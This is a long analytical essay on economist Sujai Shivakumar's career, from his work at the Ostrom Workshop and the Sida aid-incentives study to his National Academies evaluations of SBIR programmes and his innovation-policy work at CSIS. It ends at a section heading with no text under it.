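# Sujai Shivakumar: From Development Economics to US Innovation Policy

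## Career, institutions and collaborators

Sujai Shivakumar is an economist who writes about how the United States government supports research, manufacturing and new technology. He first worked on foreign aid. In 2005 he published *The Constitution of Development*, which he wrote alone, and *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, in which he and three co-authors asked why aid so often fails. By then he had joined the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body to the US government, where he worked on evaluations of federal programmes for small firms and manufacturers. Later he directed Renewing American Innovation (RAI), a programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. His subjects there have included semiconductors, export controls and, more recently, data centres.

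The link between Shivakumar's work on aid agencies and his work on chip factories, if there is one, is an interest in institutions, meaning the formal and informal rules that shape what people expect of one another and what they gain or lose by acting. His employers had quite different ways of deciding whose views a report presents, so how far a text can be read as his own opinion depends on where he was working when it was published.

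### George Mason and the Ostrom Workshop

Shivakumar took his doctorate in economics at George Mason University in Virginia. He specialised in constitutional political economy, which studies how people choose the basic rules they will live under, rather than the bargains they strike once those rules exist. According to the author notes in the book on aid by Gibson, Andersson and colleagues, he then did postdoctoral research in the political economy of development at Indiana University.

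CSIS's profile, *Sujai Shivakumar*, mentions his doctorate and his time as an Earhart Foundation scholar at Indiana in the same sentence, which could be misread to mean that he earned the doctorate there too. Neither the publisher nor CSIS gives a year for the degree or the fellowship, but both came before the 2005 author notes, which describe him as already working in Washington.

The Workshop in Political Theory and Policy Analysis, now known as the Ostrom Workshop, hosted Shivakumar at Indiana. The political scientists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom founded it to study how people make and enforce their own rules. It is a university research centre whose scholars are responsible for the conclusions in their own books. Some funding comes from outside the university, and the Earhart Foundation, a private American foundation, supported Shivakumar's stay.

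Elinor Ostrom was co-director of the Workshop and a professor of political science when she worked with Shivakumar on the aid book, and later won the Nobel prize in economics. The other two co-authors had more direct experience of aid. Clark Gibson, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, had been a consultant to the World Bank and the United States Agency for International Development. Krister Andersson had worked on aid since 1991, as an international civil servant and consultant for the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, among others, and had advised Ecuador's environment ministry on environmental conflicts in 1997 and 1998. He was a postdoctoral fellow at an Indiana centre for research on institutions and the environment that Ostrom also co-directed. Half of the team had therefore been paid by the kind of organisation whose incentives the book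 examines, which gave them inside knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for the staff.

Later biographies usually shorten the book's list of four authors. CSIS, for example, describes Shivakumar as co-author "with Nobel Laureate Elinor Ostrom" and omits Andersson and Gibson, whose name comes first on the book.

According to a Stanford Law School conference biography credited to CSIS, he wrote both books at the Ostrom Workshop, but the 2005 author notes describe him as an official of the National Academies. He probably did most or all of the research at Indiana and changed jobs before the books appeared. He kept his academic interests after the move. SIOE's *Sujai J Shivakumar*, a member listing from the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics, places him at the National Academies and gives his research topics as constitutions and political systems, and economic institutions and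 performance.

### The National Academies

Shivakumar's new employer was the Board on Science, Technology, and Economic Policy (STEP), a standing board of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The Academies are private, nonprofit bodies that advise the government under a charter from Congress. Federal agencies pay for many of the studies, and Congress sometimes orders one by law. For each study the Academies appoint a committee of experts, who usually serve unpaid, and the findings are the committee's. *A Vision for the Manufacturing USA Program in 2030 and 2035* (2026), for example, came from a committee of the same name, which the Academies had set up to consider the future of a federal network of manufacturing institutes.

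Staff members at the Academies organise committee studies and help to write them, but the committees decide the conclusions. CSIS credits Shivakumar with contributing to more than 50 assessments of American and foreign innovation programmes during his years there, and with leading major studies of advanced manufacturing, small business growth, workforce development and entrepreneurship. The figure is a fair measure of his experience, but the reports' recommendations are a poor guide to his opinions because they reflect what each committee could agree on.

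Much of this work fell in areas that Charles Wessner directed, and his career and Shivakumar's largely overlap. According to CSIS's *Charles Wessner*, he spent two decades at the Academies and founded their programme on technology, innovation and entrepreneurship. By September 2006 he was running a review of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), which reserves part of federal research money for small firms. A profile from that month by the Council of Canadian Academies, *Charles Wessner* (2006), put SBIR spending at $2.2 billion a year, 96 percent of it from five agencies. Wessner also held a research fellowship at Indiana University at the time, though the profile does not connect it with the Ostrom Workshop.

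About seven years later, Wessner was still directing studies of SBIR, as well as of state and regional innovation programmes and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal service that helps smaller manufacturers. He had also launched the Academies' Innovation Policy Forum. These details come from *Charles W. Wessner*, a speaker profile published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. He is now a research professor at Georgetown University, where he teaches innovation policy. His 2020 book, *Regional Renaissance*, describes how state and private investment built a nanotechnology cluster around Albany, New York.

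Shivakumar later directed the Innovation Policy Forum. The published biographies do not date his appointment, but it probably came after December 2013, because Wessner's ITIF profile lists events up to that month and still describes Wessner as in charge of the wider programme.

### Public administration and retail data

Shivakumar had two shorter engagements before CSIS. He helped prepare studies for the National Academy of Public Administration, which advises on how government agencies run and is separate from the similarly named National Academies. According to Stanford Law School's biography, the studies covered how federal laboratories pass their technology to industry and who should manage space situational awareness, the tracking of objects in orbit.

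He was then associate director of the Center for Data Innovation, a part of ITIF, assigned to study data in the retail sector. The dated work in ITIF's *Sujai Shivakumar* runs from 3 March to 26 May 2021. One article proposed that brands, online marketplaces and police share data to catch counterfeits. Another argued against states making marketplaces liable for defective products, saying this would threaten many marketplaces and do little for safety. Comments to US Customs and Border Protection urged the agency to enforce a rule requiring electronic data to be sent ahead of all international mail.

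Shivakumar held the post briefly, and later biographies say little about it. But his writing changed there. After years of helping committees reach agreed findings, he was putting his name to arguments for and against particular rules.

### CSIS

CSIS (2021) announced RAI on 23 February of that year, before Shivakumar joined, with Alexander Kersten as its leader. Its two senior advisers had recently left the government, where Walter Copan had run the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Andrei Iancu had run the US Patent and Trademark Office. CSIS presented the project as a response to growing competition in science and technology, especially from China. Kersten is now the programme's deputy director, according to its CSIS web page, *Renewing American Innovation*.

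CSIS has not published a start date for Shivakumar, but he probably joined between late May 2021 and May 2022. He was still working at the Center for Data Innovation in late May 2021. Wessner (2026), in *Computing Power and Competition*, testimony to a House subcommittee, cites a CSIS paper on the chip industry by Shivakumar, Wessner and Thomas Howell and dates it 20 May 2022. The byline doesn't quite prove that Shivakumar had a job at CSIS by then, since Wessner has written for CSIS as a non-resident adviser. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, a report on the export controls that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022, is firmer evidence. The report has a 2022 copyright, and its author note lists Shivakumar as director and senior fellow of RAI.

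Shivakumar directed RAI for at least three years. In July 2025 he testified to Congress on Chinese industrial espionage. He was still director on 12 February 2026, according to the author note in CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a commentary on the government's purchase of shares in private companies. His current CSIS profile lists him as a former director of RAI and a non-resident senior technical expert in the Economic Security and Technology Department. Navin Girishankar, who previously worked at the World Bank, leads the department's team of more than 50 (CSIS, *Navin Girishankar*).

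CSIS does not date that change either. Its profile of Shivakumar includes a report of 21 September 2026 and an event of 28 September, so he had given up the directorship between 12 February and about the end of September. "Non-resident" at a think tank normally means an affiliation without a full-time staff job, though CSIS published three reports with his name on them in August and September 2026.

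CSIS calls itself bipartisan and nonprofit, and takes no position on specific policies. According to the notice at the end of *A Seismic Shift*, a CSIS report expresses only the views of its named authors. In *Barriers to Supply Chain Modernization and Factor Productivity Enhancements*, his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee, Shivakumar made the same disclaimer and said the views were his own. His CSIS writings are therefore much better evidence of what he thinks than anything from the Academies, although most of the longer ones have co-authors.

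CSIS paid for a webcast in June 2026 out of its general support, according to its *Manufacturing USA in 2030 and 2035* (2026). Shivakumar moderated the discussion, which was about the Academies' new report on the manufacturing institutes, the sort of study he used to help produce. Other work has outside sponsors. *Chicago's Emerging Quantum Innovation Cluster*, by Wessner and Howell, acknowledges support from NIST through the research organisation SRI International.

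NIST has a stake in this field. It runs the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, and Wessner's House testimony of April 2026 recommended continued investment in NIST. CSIS also lists Wessner as an advisory board member of the National Institute for Industry and Career Advancement, which supports technical training. He urged the subcommittee to expand programmes of the kind the institute supports, and Shivakumar praised the institute's programmes to the Joint Economic Committee. CSIS discloses both the sponsor and the board membership, and people who know a programme well often advise it. Still, readers weighing praise for these bodies should know about the ties.

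Wessner has continued his partnership with Shivakumar at CSIS, where he is a non-resident senior adviser to RAI. The two have written together on semiconductors, universities and regional technology clusters.

The third regular author, Thomas Howell, came from outside the Academies. He is an international trade attorney who specialises in the semiconductor industry and works as a consultant to RAI. His background suits the subject because export controls and subsidies involve trade law as well as economics. *A Seismic Shift* was an early product of the three-way collaboration. The three were still writing together in September 2026, when CSIS published two more of their reports within a week, one on export controls and the other on a shortage of memory chips.

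## Institutional theory and the interview study of Swedish aid

Shivakumar's own theory starts from failed states rather than aid. In *The Place of Indigenous Institutions in Constitutional Order*, he argues that states in Africa and elsewhere fail, with the conflict that comes with it, because their formal structures do not match indigenous institutions, the practices that local groups have worked out for themselves. He presented the paper at a conference in Addis Ababa on African principles of conflict resolution (Shivakumar 1999) and published it in 2003.

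Shivakumar starts from problems of collective action, in which several people must contribute to get a result they all want. Over time, each group that faces such problems develops practices and expectations that suit its circumstances. The practices also give members a common way to interpret one another's actions, so each person can use what they know about the place and its people. Suppose villagers share an irrigation channel, and everyone knows whose turn it is and what happens to people who take water out of turn. If a new law hands the channel to a ministry in the capital, the villagers lose the authority to enforce their rules, and the ministry lacks the knowledge to write better ones. He concludes that a constitution should link such local systems and set the terms on which they develop.

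The last clause matters because local rules can also protect the powerful, and a constitution that merely preserved those rules would keep that protection in place. The diagnosis is harder to accept as it stands. Testing it would require comparing states whose structures fit local institutions well with states whose structures fit them badly, while accounting for war, poverty and colonial borders.

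In *The Constitution of Development* (2005), Shivakumar extended the argument to economic development and rejected the idea that a unitary state makes development happen. His alternative owes much to Vincent Ostrom, on whom he published a comment the same year. Ostrom called a system polycentric if it has many partly independent centres of decision that adjust to each other under a general set of rules. According to McGinnis's *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop* (2020), Ostrom thought that the efficiency of such a system depends on whether its units match the scale of the problems they handle, cooperate, and have some way of settling conflicts.

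### The Institutional Analysis and Development framework

Scholars at the Ostrom Workshop study such arrangements with the Institutional Analysis and Development (IAD) framework, a checklist of factors to examine. The framework makes no predictions by itself. McGinnis, a former director of the Workshop, distinguishes a framework, which sorts the relevant factors into categories, from a theory, which proposes causes, and a model, which gives exact relationships between particular variables.

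An analyst begins with the setting. This includes the physical conditions (water runs out if people take too much, while a radio broadcast doesn't), the community's shared values and level of trust, and the rules people follow in practice, which may differ from the written ones.

The analyst next describes the "action situation", the point at which people make choices that affect one another. This description covers who takes part, which positions they hold, what each may do, what each knows, how much control each has over the result, which results are possible, and what everyone gains or gives up. For example, an official at an aid agency might have the authority to approve payments but know the village only through a consultant's reports, while the villagers know far more about it but cannot approve anything.

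Each of these features results from a rule that people set elsewhere. Day-to-day decisions are "operational" choices. Policymakers set the rules for those decisions through "collective choice", and "constitutional" choices determine who gets to make policy and how. If a higher-level rule gave villagers the right to dismiss the consultant, the consultant would have a reason to please them as well as the donor.

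Finally, the participants judge the outcome, and their judgement feeds back into what they do next. This feedback is weak in aid. Svensson (2006), in *The institutional economics of foreign aid*, observes that the taxpayers who finance aid and the people meant to benefit live in different countries and have different politicians to complain to. Although many individuals are responsible for making aid work, nobody is really held to account.

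### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described one of the incentive problems in aid in his 1975 essay "The Samaritan's dilemma". A Samaritan who always helps gives the recipient a reason to make less effort. Ostrom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) adapted his game to aid in *Aid, Incentives, and Sustainability*. Each cell below lists the donor's payoff first and the recipient's second.

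| | Recipient makes a high effort | Recipient makes a low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Donor gives no help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Donor helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |

If the recipient makes a high effort, the donor gets 4 by helping and 2 by refusing. If the recipient makes a low effort, the donor gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing. Helping is better for the donor in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy. The recipient can work this out and needs to consider only the bottom row, where the donor helps and the recipient gets 4 for a low effort and 3 for a high one. The donor therefore helps, the recipient makes a low effort, and neither can gain by changing course alone.

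In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, both players end up worse off than they could have been. Here the recipient gets the best possible payoff, and only the donor is disappointed, having hoped for 4 and received 3. To call this outcome a failure of aid, one has to add something the table leaves out, such as the long-run harm that dependence does to the recipient.

A donor could escape this dilemma by making a believable threat to withhold help. If low effort meant no help, the recipient would get 3 for high effort and 1 for low effort, and so would work. But once the recipient has slackened, the donor loses 2 by carrying out the threat, and the recipient knows it. Buchanan's remedy, as an article in ProMarket describes it, is for the Samaritan to accept that loss until the recipient makes the effort. On these numbers, the donor loses 2 by refusing for one round but gets 1 more than before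 in each later round of help with high effort, so two such rounds could make up the loss. The recipient has to believe throughout that the donor would refuse again.

Buchanan did not assume any particular motive for the donor, although later writers have often assumed altruism. In *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* (2023), Dughera and Marciano add altruism to the game and find that it produces the dilemma only if the donor also dislikes helping somebody who gives nothing back. An aid agency may keep helping for reasons that have little to do with compassion, such as needing to spend its budget.

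### Inside the Swedish aid agency

The Workshop team looked for such reasons at Sida, the Swedish International Development Cooperation Agency. Sida's evaluation department, which reported directly to the agency's board, wanted to know whether aid itself creates incentives that undermine lasting results. It asked for proposals in November 1999, and the contract with Indiana University took effect in February 2000. Elinor Ostrom led the team, which contributed money beyond what Sida paid. The team finished its report in December 2001, and Sida published it in 2002.

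Ostrom and colleagues held 111 interviews in Stockholm, with Sida staff at all levels, consultants, and officials at two ministries. They held another 66 in India and Zambia in connection with five projects that Sida supported. They promised the interviewees anonymity and identified them in the text only by number. They also reviewed more than 100 Sida documents.

The two Indian projects dealt with degraded forests in Orissa and electricity in Maharashtra, and the Zambian projects with electricity and natural resources. The preface credits the chapter on contractors to Krister Andersson and Matt Auer, a professor in the wider Workshop team, but does not specify which authors did the fieldwork in India and Zambia. Shivakumar's share is therefore hard to identify, and it's safer to treat the findings as the team's.

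For the chapter on Sida's internal organisation, the researchers interviewed randomly chosen staff and some key managers, so the answers are reasonable evidence of how people at headquarters saw their jobs. The evidence on projects is thinner. Five projects can show how a perverse incentive (a reward or penalty that leads people to an outcome nobody intended) works, but not how common it is across a whole agency, let alone across all donors. Sida had also asked how much of the lack of lasting results came from perverse incentives rather than other causes. Interviews can't measure that share. Measuring it would require comparing many projects with stronger and weaker incentives of each kind.

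The preface lists the people interviewed in India and Zambia as Sida staff, recipient government officials and members of project organisations. It does not list villagers and other intended beneficiaries as a separate group. This is another gap, and an awkward one given what the team went on to recommend.

The clearest finding was that staff were under pressure to spend. Government agencies generally have to use their money in the budget year for which parliament grants it. According to Sida's *Incentive Analysis* (2002), a newsletter summary of the study, two-thirds of the staff interviewed said that their managers monitored the rate of spending from day to day. The team argued that this may lead staff to favour quantity and speed over quality, and large projects over small ones, because large projects use up money faster. The interviews are better evidence of the monitoring than of its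 effects, since managers who watch spending may also watch quality.

Staff also had few reasons to learn which projects last. They moved quickly between assignments, and those who returned from the field rarely passed on what they knew to their replacements. Promotion did not depend on how past projects had turned out. The ratio of temporary to permanent staff rose from 11.7 percent in 1995 to 15.1 percent in 1999, a fairly small change that probably mattered less than the frequent changes of assignment.

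Evaluations might have made up for some of this, but more than four in five of the staff interviewed considered them largely ineffective for learning. They tended to come too late to affect the main decisions, and Sida rarely involved people from the partner country directly in them. The staff's judgment is especially credible because they had little obvious reason to criticize a routine part of their own agency's work.

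The team found that Sida's staff were highly committed and cooperated well, and that the agency offered plenty of training. But its rules gave staff little reason to find out whether a project's benefits lasted.

Consultants made the problem worse, though they too were responding sensibly to their position. They often had the closest contact with the people receiving aid. Sida officially wanted the recipient organisation to own the project by making the main decisions and supervising the consultant, but both consultants and recipients often regarded the Sida desk officer as the real supervisor. A consultant who hoped for another contract had to please Sida, which often saw only the short-term results. It was therefore safest for the consultant to keep tight control of the project and delegate as little as possible to the intended beneficiaries.

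### Who owns a project

The Orissa case showed how "ownership" of an aid project could go wrong. The project was meant to build capacity for managing degraded forests with local participation. But according to Sida, the project's owners effectively blocked that participation because they had "incentives to receive aid but to delay reform."

This closely resembles the bottom right-hand cell of the game, where the donor helps and the recipient makes no effort. But the game has only one recipient, while in Orissa the people who controlled the aid were not the people it was supposed to benefit. A donor who cut off help to punish the first group would also have hurt the second. The case fits Shivakumar's earlier theory rather better, since the trouble lay between a formal structure and the people it was supposed to serve.

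The team's answer was to give ownership to the beneficiaries themselves. In Sida's summary, this requires that they:

- express a demand for the aid;
- have some control over the resources;
- put in some of their own assets;
- have clear responsibilities and a part in deciding whether the project continues.

The main report has a slightly different version, which replaces control over resources with obtaining benefits. The difference matters because people can benefit from a project they have no power over.

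The third condition changes the game most directly. When help is guaranteed, the recipient gains 1 by reducing effort. If reducing effort also puts more than 1 of the recipient's own assets at risk, high effort becomes the better choice, and the donor no longer needs a threat. But the poorest people have the least to put in, although they might contribute labour.

The team called the four conditions necessary but not sufficient for lasting results. Five projects cannot establish that the conditions are necessary, because a single lasting project that lacked one of them would refute the claim, and the researchers did not search Sida's portfolio for such a project. The conditions are plausible advice, supported by some theory and consistent with a few cases.

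Other recommendations followed from the findings. Beneficiary organisations should have a greater say in hiring, monitoring and dismissing consultants, and beneficiaries should take part in evaluations. Sida should analyse incentives before and after each project, and should state exactly what is supposed to last, for how long, and how it will be measured.

### Sida's response

Sida accepted some of this and objected to the rest. In its formal response, the agency complained of methodological limitations in how the study understood Sida's role, and maintained that Sida had applied the conditions for ownership "for a long time". The second point is hard to reconcile with the Orissa project, or with consultants who took their lead from the desk officer. The study's evidence was about how ownership worked in practice, which can differ from policy.

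Later work for Sida suggests that the matter was far from settled. In 2002, Sida commissioned four major studies that dealt with ownership. Edgren reviewed them in *Donorship, Ownership and Partnership* and concluded that national ownership is elusive and that both partners have to strive for it deliberately. National ownership differs from ownership by beneficiaries, but it should be easier to arrange.

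Sida had a stronger argument against linking careers to project results. It argued that such a link would give staff a reason to choose easy projects in easy countries and avoid places with weak institutions, where the need is greatest. This is a good argument, and it resembles the researchers' own point that a well-meant reward can produce an outcome nobody wants. Sida added that the idea wrongly implied that the agency owned and controlled the projects.

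The agency agreed to use evaluations more for learning, and promised its staff a practical tool for analysing institutions and incentives. Its evaluation department kept working on the subject. In *Changing Rules*, a synthesis of Sida's evaluation findings, Eriksson Skoog (2007) treated formal and informal rules as a key to sustainable development and poverty reduction.

### The book and its reviewers

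In *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, Gibson and colleagues turned the report into a book for a wider readership. Both have eleven chapters in much the same order, running from theory through Sida's internal incentives and its contractors to India, Zambia and the lessons. The book's chapter titles are more general. The one on Sida's organisation, for example, refers to incentives "inside a development agency". But the case studies still cover Swedish aid, and the book should not count as independent confirmation of the report's findings.

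Inge Kaul (2007) of the United Nations' Office of Development Studies notes in a review with the same title as the book, *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, that the authors start from the premise that something is wrong with aid. They cite studies from the 1990s that found little connection between how much aid a country received and changes in its growth or poverty. Those studies looked at whole countries, while the authors' own evidence comes from one agency and five projects. Perverse incentives of the kind they describe could explain the disappointing national figures, but so could other things, such as donors often sending aid to countries that are already in trouble.

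The economist Peter Leeson liked the book and wanted it to go further. In his review, also titled *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, Leeson (2008) praised the case studies and the discussion of incentives and information. But he found the IAD framework, with its arrows and "action arenas", needlessly complicated and thought the later chapters made perfect sense without it.

He has a point, since a reader can understand why a consultant wants to please Sida without knowing the seven parts of an action situation. Even McGinnis concedes that the framework's vocabulary puts outsiders off. The framework is probably more useful to researchers than to readers, because an investigator who has to ask what each participant knows and controls is less likely to stop at the first culprit. It is impossible to tell from the finished book whether the team would have missed anything without it.

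Leeson also complained that the reforms were too mild for the diagnosis. Aid agencies don't go out of business when they fail, and in his view the authors' proposals left the main problems of incentives and information untouched. He argued that countries with secure property rights and good policies can grow without aid, and that aid won't work in countries that lack them. On that reasoning, aid isn't useful anywhere, and abolishing it might be the most sensible course.

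The conclusion goes well beyond what the Sida study can support, since the team never estimated whether Swedish aid did more good than harm. It also depends on sorting whole countries into those with good institutions and those without. Shivakumar's 1999 paper suggests why this may be too crude. A country with a failing state can still have local institutions that solve problems well, and aid might strengthen them if their members controlled it. But an agency would have to reach them first, and as Svensson points out, official aid is largely a relationship between governments. In Orissa, Sweden funded a project designed around local participation, but the project's owners still kept local people out.

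## Evaluating small-business research grants at the National Academies

The Sida study relied on interviews about a handful of projects. At the National Academies, Shivakumar studied a programme that makes thousands of awards, which gave researchers enough cases to compile statistics. But the statistics did not establish how much the winners would have achieved without the money.

### How SBIR and STTR work

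Congress created the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program in 1982, when competition from Japan had raised doubts about whether American industry could turn research into products. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had already tried giving some of its research money to small technology firms, according to the National Academies' *SBIR/STTR at the Department of Energy* (2016). Roland Tibbetts, who worked at the NSF, had argued for this in 1976.

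SBIR is funded entirely from federal agencies' research budgets. Each agency that spends at least $100 million a year on research outside its own laboratories must reserve a share of that money for small firms, so the amount reserved falls when Congress cuts the agency's outside research. The share began at 0.2 percent and is now 3.2 percent. Agencies that spend at least $1 billion must reserve another 0.45 percent for Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), which Congress added in 1992. In fiscal year 2022 the agencies committed $4.4 billion to SBIR awards and $662 million to STTR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026).

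A firm first competes for a Phase I award, which pays for a feasibility study. Phase II pays for the research and development itself. Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern, who have all worked on Academies reviews of the programmes, give the current limits as $305,000 for Phase I and $2 million for Phase II in *Nurturing America's Seed Fund* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Phase III is commercialisation, which the firm must fund from other sources, such as investors, customers or other federal accounts. Many firms get stuck in the funding gap between a proven idea and a product that sells, known in the field as the valley of death.

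In fiscal year 2015, the Department of Energy funded 18 percent of Phase I applications and 60 percent of Phase II applications. At those rates, about one in nine Phase I applications would lead to a Phase II award.

STTR follows the same phases but requires the firm to share the work with a university or other research institution. The firm must do at least 40 percent of the research and the institution at least 30 percent. The lead researcher can keep a university job, whereas SBIR requires that person to work mainly for the firm.

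Agencies use the programmes differently. The Defense Department and NASA have traditionally awarded contracts, which often call for a prototype, and they may later buy the product. NSF awards grants and has little use for most of the products, so its firms have to find private customers or investors. The Energy Department uses both grants and contracts but rarely buys the result. Private sales are therefore a reasonable way to judge whether an NSF award succeeded, but a poor way to judge an award for a missile component that only the Pentagon would want.

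### Shivakumar's role in the reports

Congress ordered the first full evaluation of SBIR in 2000. *An Assessment of the SBIR Program* (2008), the overview report from that round by the National Research Council, then the Academies' operating arm, lists Charles Wessner as study director and editor and Shivakumar as senior program officer. During the second round, Shivakumar succeeded Wessner as study director on 1 April 2014, according to the staff list in the Council's *SBIR at the Department of Defense* (2014).

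He was still study director when the Energy Department report came out in 2016, and he signed its preface with the committee's chair, Jacques Gansler. As usual at the Academies, the committee was responsible for the content. Robin Gaster, a consultant, was lead researcher, and an outside firm ran the survey.

These two rounds account for fewer than half of the 50-odd assessments mentioned in his CSIS biography. The first produced 11 publications. The second was planned to produce seven reports and some workshop summaries, according to the National Academies' *Capitalizing on Science, Technology, and Innovation* project page.

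### The Energy Department survey

The Energy Department paid for the 2016 study but declined to share its data on outcomes, citing privacy, so the committee relied on a survey of the lead researchers on Phase II awards made in fiscal years 2001 to 2010. It chose Phase II because it expected those projects to be closer to the market. The survey ran from December 2014 to April 2015, and the surveyors tried to reach each researcher up to six times by email and telephone.

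| Stage of the survey | Awards |
|---|---|
| Phase II awards on the department's list | 1,325 |
| Left after a limit of two per researcher and the removal of incomplete records | 1,077 |
| Left after the removal of researchers whom the surveyors could not reach | 494 |
| Responses | 269 |

The committee reported a response rate of 54.5 percent for the 494 awards whose researchers it could reach, or 25 percent for the 1,077. The lower figure better reflects how much of the programme the survey covered.

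Of those who replied, 49 percent reported some sales, up from 39 percent in a similar survey in 2005, and another 23 percent expected sales later. Most of the sales were small. A quarter of the projects with sales had earned less than $100,000, while about a third had earned more than $1 million, or roughly one in six of all the projects in the survey. The committee conceded that few of the companies were a commercial success. The median firm had 10 employees both at the time of the award and at the time of the survey.

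Sales were only one of the goals Congress had set. The committee concluded that the department's SBIR programme was also stimulating innovation and meeting federal research needs, but was failing to bring in enough firms owned by women and minorities. Firms owned by women received fewer than 9 percent of Phase I awards.

Case studies of 12 firms added detail that the survey could not. XIA, for example, makes instruments for large particle accelerators. The market is tiny because few such machines exist, but according to the National Academies, some experiments could not run without the instruments. Another firm, Muons, had become ineligible for awards because it had sold too little, and began winning them again after it became more commercial. The committee chose the firms for variety, so the case studies show how an award can help but can't be used to estimate how often awards do.

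The committee's recommendations put better data first. It wanted the department to track outcomes and use what it learned to manage the programme, much as the Workshop team had wanted from Sida. It also called for:

- more outreach to women and minorities, without quotas;
- help for firms after Phase II ends;
- closer links with the national laboratories;
- a better review process, since reviewers worked separately and often only two of them read a proposal;
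- monitoring of repeat awards and of the age of the firms that win them.

### The missing comparison

In 97 percent of the replies, the researcher's company was still in business. Failed companies were much less likely to have a working email address, so the survey probably overstates success. Some of the missing firms, though, may have done very well and been bought by larger ones, and leaving them out would lower the measured success rate. Under the extreme assumption that none of the projects without replies among the 1,077 had reached sales, the share with sales would fall from 49 to about 12 percent.

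Even a perfect response rate would not have solved the harder problem of knowing whether the awards caused the firms' successes. According to a Cato Institute critique of government technology subsidies, officials who pick the most promising proposals may pick the ones that firms would have financed anyway. An agency could then fund many successful products without having caused any of them. When the committee asked about this, 71 percent of respondents said their project probably or definitely would not have gone ahead without the award. But people who may apply again have a reason to give that answer, and few can know what they would have done otherwise.

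The committee tried to find a comparison group but gave up. The National Academies explain that commercial databases had too little detail to identify similar firms, and that the committee decided firms with only a Phase I award were not a suitable match. The committee was also instructed "not to consider if SBIR should exist or not". Its findings are useful to someone running the programme, but they don't establish that it is worth its cost.

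Economists who compared SBIR winners with other firms had reached conflicting results. In the 1990s Joshua Lerner of Harvard Business School found that winners grew significantly faster than similar firms over ten years. An econometric study published in 2000 found that the grants had no effect on employment, and that firms cut their own research spending by a dollar for each dollar they received. Larger firms that did more research also won more grants, so simply comparing winners with all other firms can mislead.

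Howell (2017) had better data for dealing with this in *Financing Innovation*. Energy Department officials rank the applicants in each competition, and a separate decision sets the cutoff for awards. Firms just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so a later difference between them probably results from the award. Howell found that a Phase I award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital and had large positive effects on patents and revenue.

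In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, an NBER summary of this research, Howell reports that the larger Phase II grant had no measurable effect apart from a small rise in citation-weighted patents. Almost 40 percent of Phase I winners never applied for Phase II, and a disproportionate number of those had venture capital. The rules may have deterred them by barring firms from changing their business strategy or being more than half owned by investors.

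This is a problem for the 2016 report because the committee surveyed only Phase II winners, many of whom may have owed their progress to the first, much smaller award. The committee knew of the research, since Howell reviewed a draft of the report and a footnote describes an early version of the results. The National Academies replied that the data covered only two of the department's offices and that Phase II projects take a long time to produce results. Both points are fair, especially for the physics programmes that Howell did not study. They make the size of the Phase II effect uncertain, but the survey cannot provide a better estimate.

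Howell also disagrees with the committee about how the awards help. Firms told the committee that an award reassured investors about their quality. Howell's results suggest that this is probably not the explanation, and that the money matters more to firms that are short of it. Among larger firms that win many awards, the grants seem to displace private investment. That might help reconcile the older studies, since the average effect across all winners would depend on how many of each kind of firm a study sampled.

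### Later reviews

Feldman and Stern co-chaired the next Academies reviews of the programmes at the Energy Department, the National Institutes of Health and NSF, according to a National Academies biography. Cohen directed the Academies' board on technology policy when Shivakumar ran the 2016 study. The three summarise these reviews and a later one of the Defense Department. They are defending their own work, but the reviews do use wider evidence than the old surveys.

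At the Energy Department, each patent by a winning firm reportedly led to three more by other firms and inventors, a benefit that a survey of winners would miss. NSF winners were more likely than non-winners to publish, patent, attract private capital or go public. That comparison is informative, but some of the gap may have existed before the grants because NSF picks firms for their promise.

The newest review, the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), came out while Congress was debating whether to renew the programmes. Cohen, Feldman and Stern report that firms in the Pentagon's programmes attract more than four dollars of other Pentagon funding for every SBIR or STTR dollar, and make up nearly a third of the defence research base. This is good evidence that the Pentagon relies on these firms, but weaker evidence that the awards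 brought in the other funding, because a firm with strong defence business would count towards the ratio whether or not SBIR had helped it.

Howell and three colleagues found that winning a conventional Air Force SBIR competition, with a tightly specified topic, had no measurable effect on patents, venture capital or the military's adoption of the technology. Winning improved all three when the Air Force let firms propose whatever they thought it needed. The design of the competition seems to have mattered a great deal, so an average for the whole Defense Department could hide awards that achieve very little.

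### The testimony of July 2025

In *Innovation in the Crosshairs*, his written testimony to the Senate small business committee on 23 July 2025, Shivakumar drew on his experience of directing SBIR assessments and called the programme "sound in concept and effective in practice". The phrase comes from the 2008 overview report, where it was the conclusion of a National Academies committee. That committee's study predated Howell's research, and the agencies under review had paid for it.

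He also told the senators that about 70,000 patents and 700 public companies could trace their origins to SBIR projects. In a footnote, he cited an April 2022 Federal News Network commentary by Robert O'Shaughnessy and no Academies assessment. The totals may well be right, but they are weak evidence of what SBIR caused, because a company that won an award and later went public might have done so without the award.

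Much of the hearing concerned China. A 2021 Defense Department report had described attempts by state-backed Chinese firms to target SBIR companies. Shivakumar argued that small firms, which often have no lawyers or security staff, needed help with cybersecurity, and that weakening the programme would be the wrong response. He also wanted stable funding and more money for the stage after Phase II, perhaps modelled on NSF awards that match private investment.

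On repeat awards, he told the committee that agencies could support both new and proven firms. He said that if a firm kept winning, Congress should first ask the programme managers why. A small field such as quantum computing might have few capable firms. He asked whether several awards to a small company were very different from several contracts for a large defence company. They are different because Congress reserved SBIR money partly to bring in firms that would struggle to win ordinary contracts, and a firm that has won dozens of awards may no longer need that protection.

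### Repeat winners and the 2026 law

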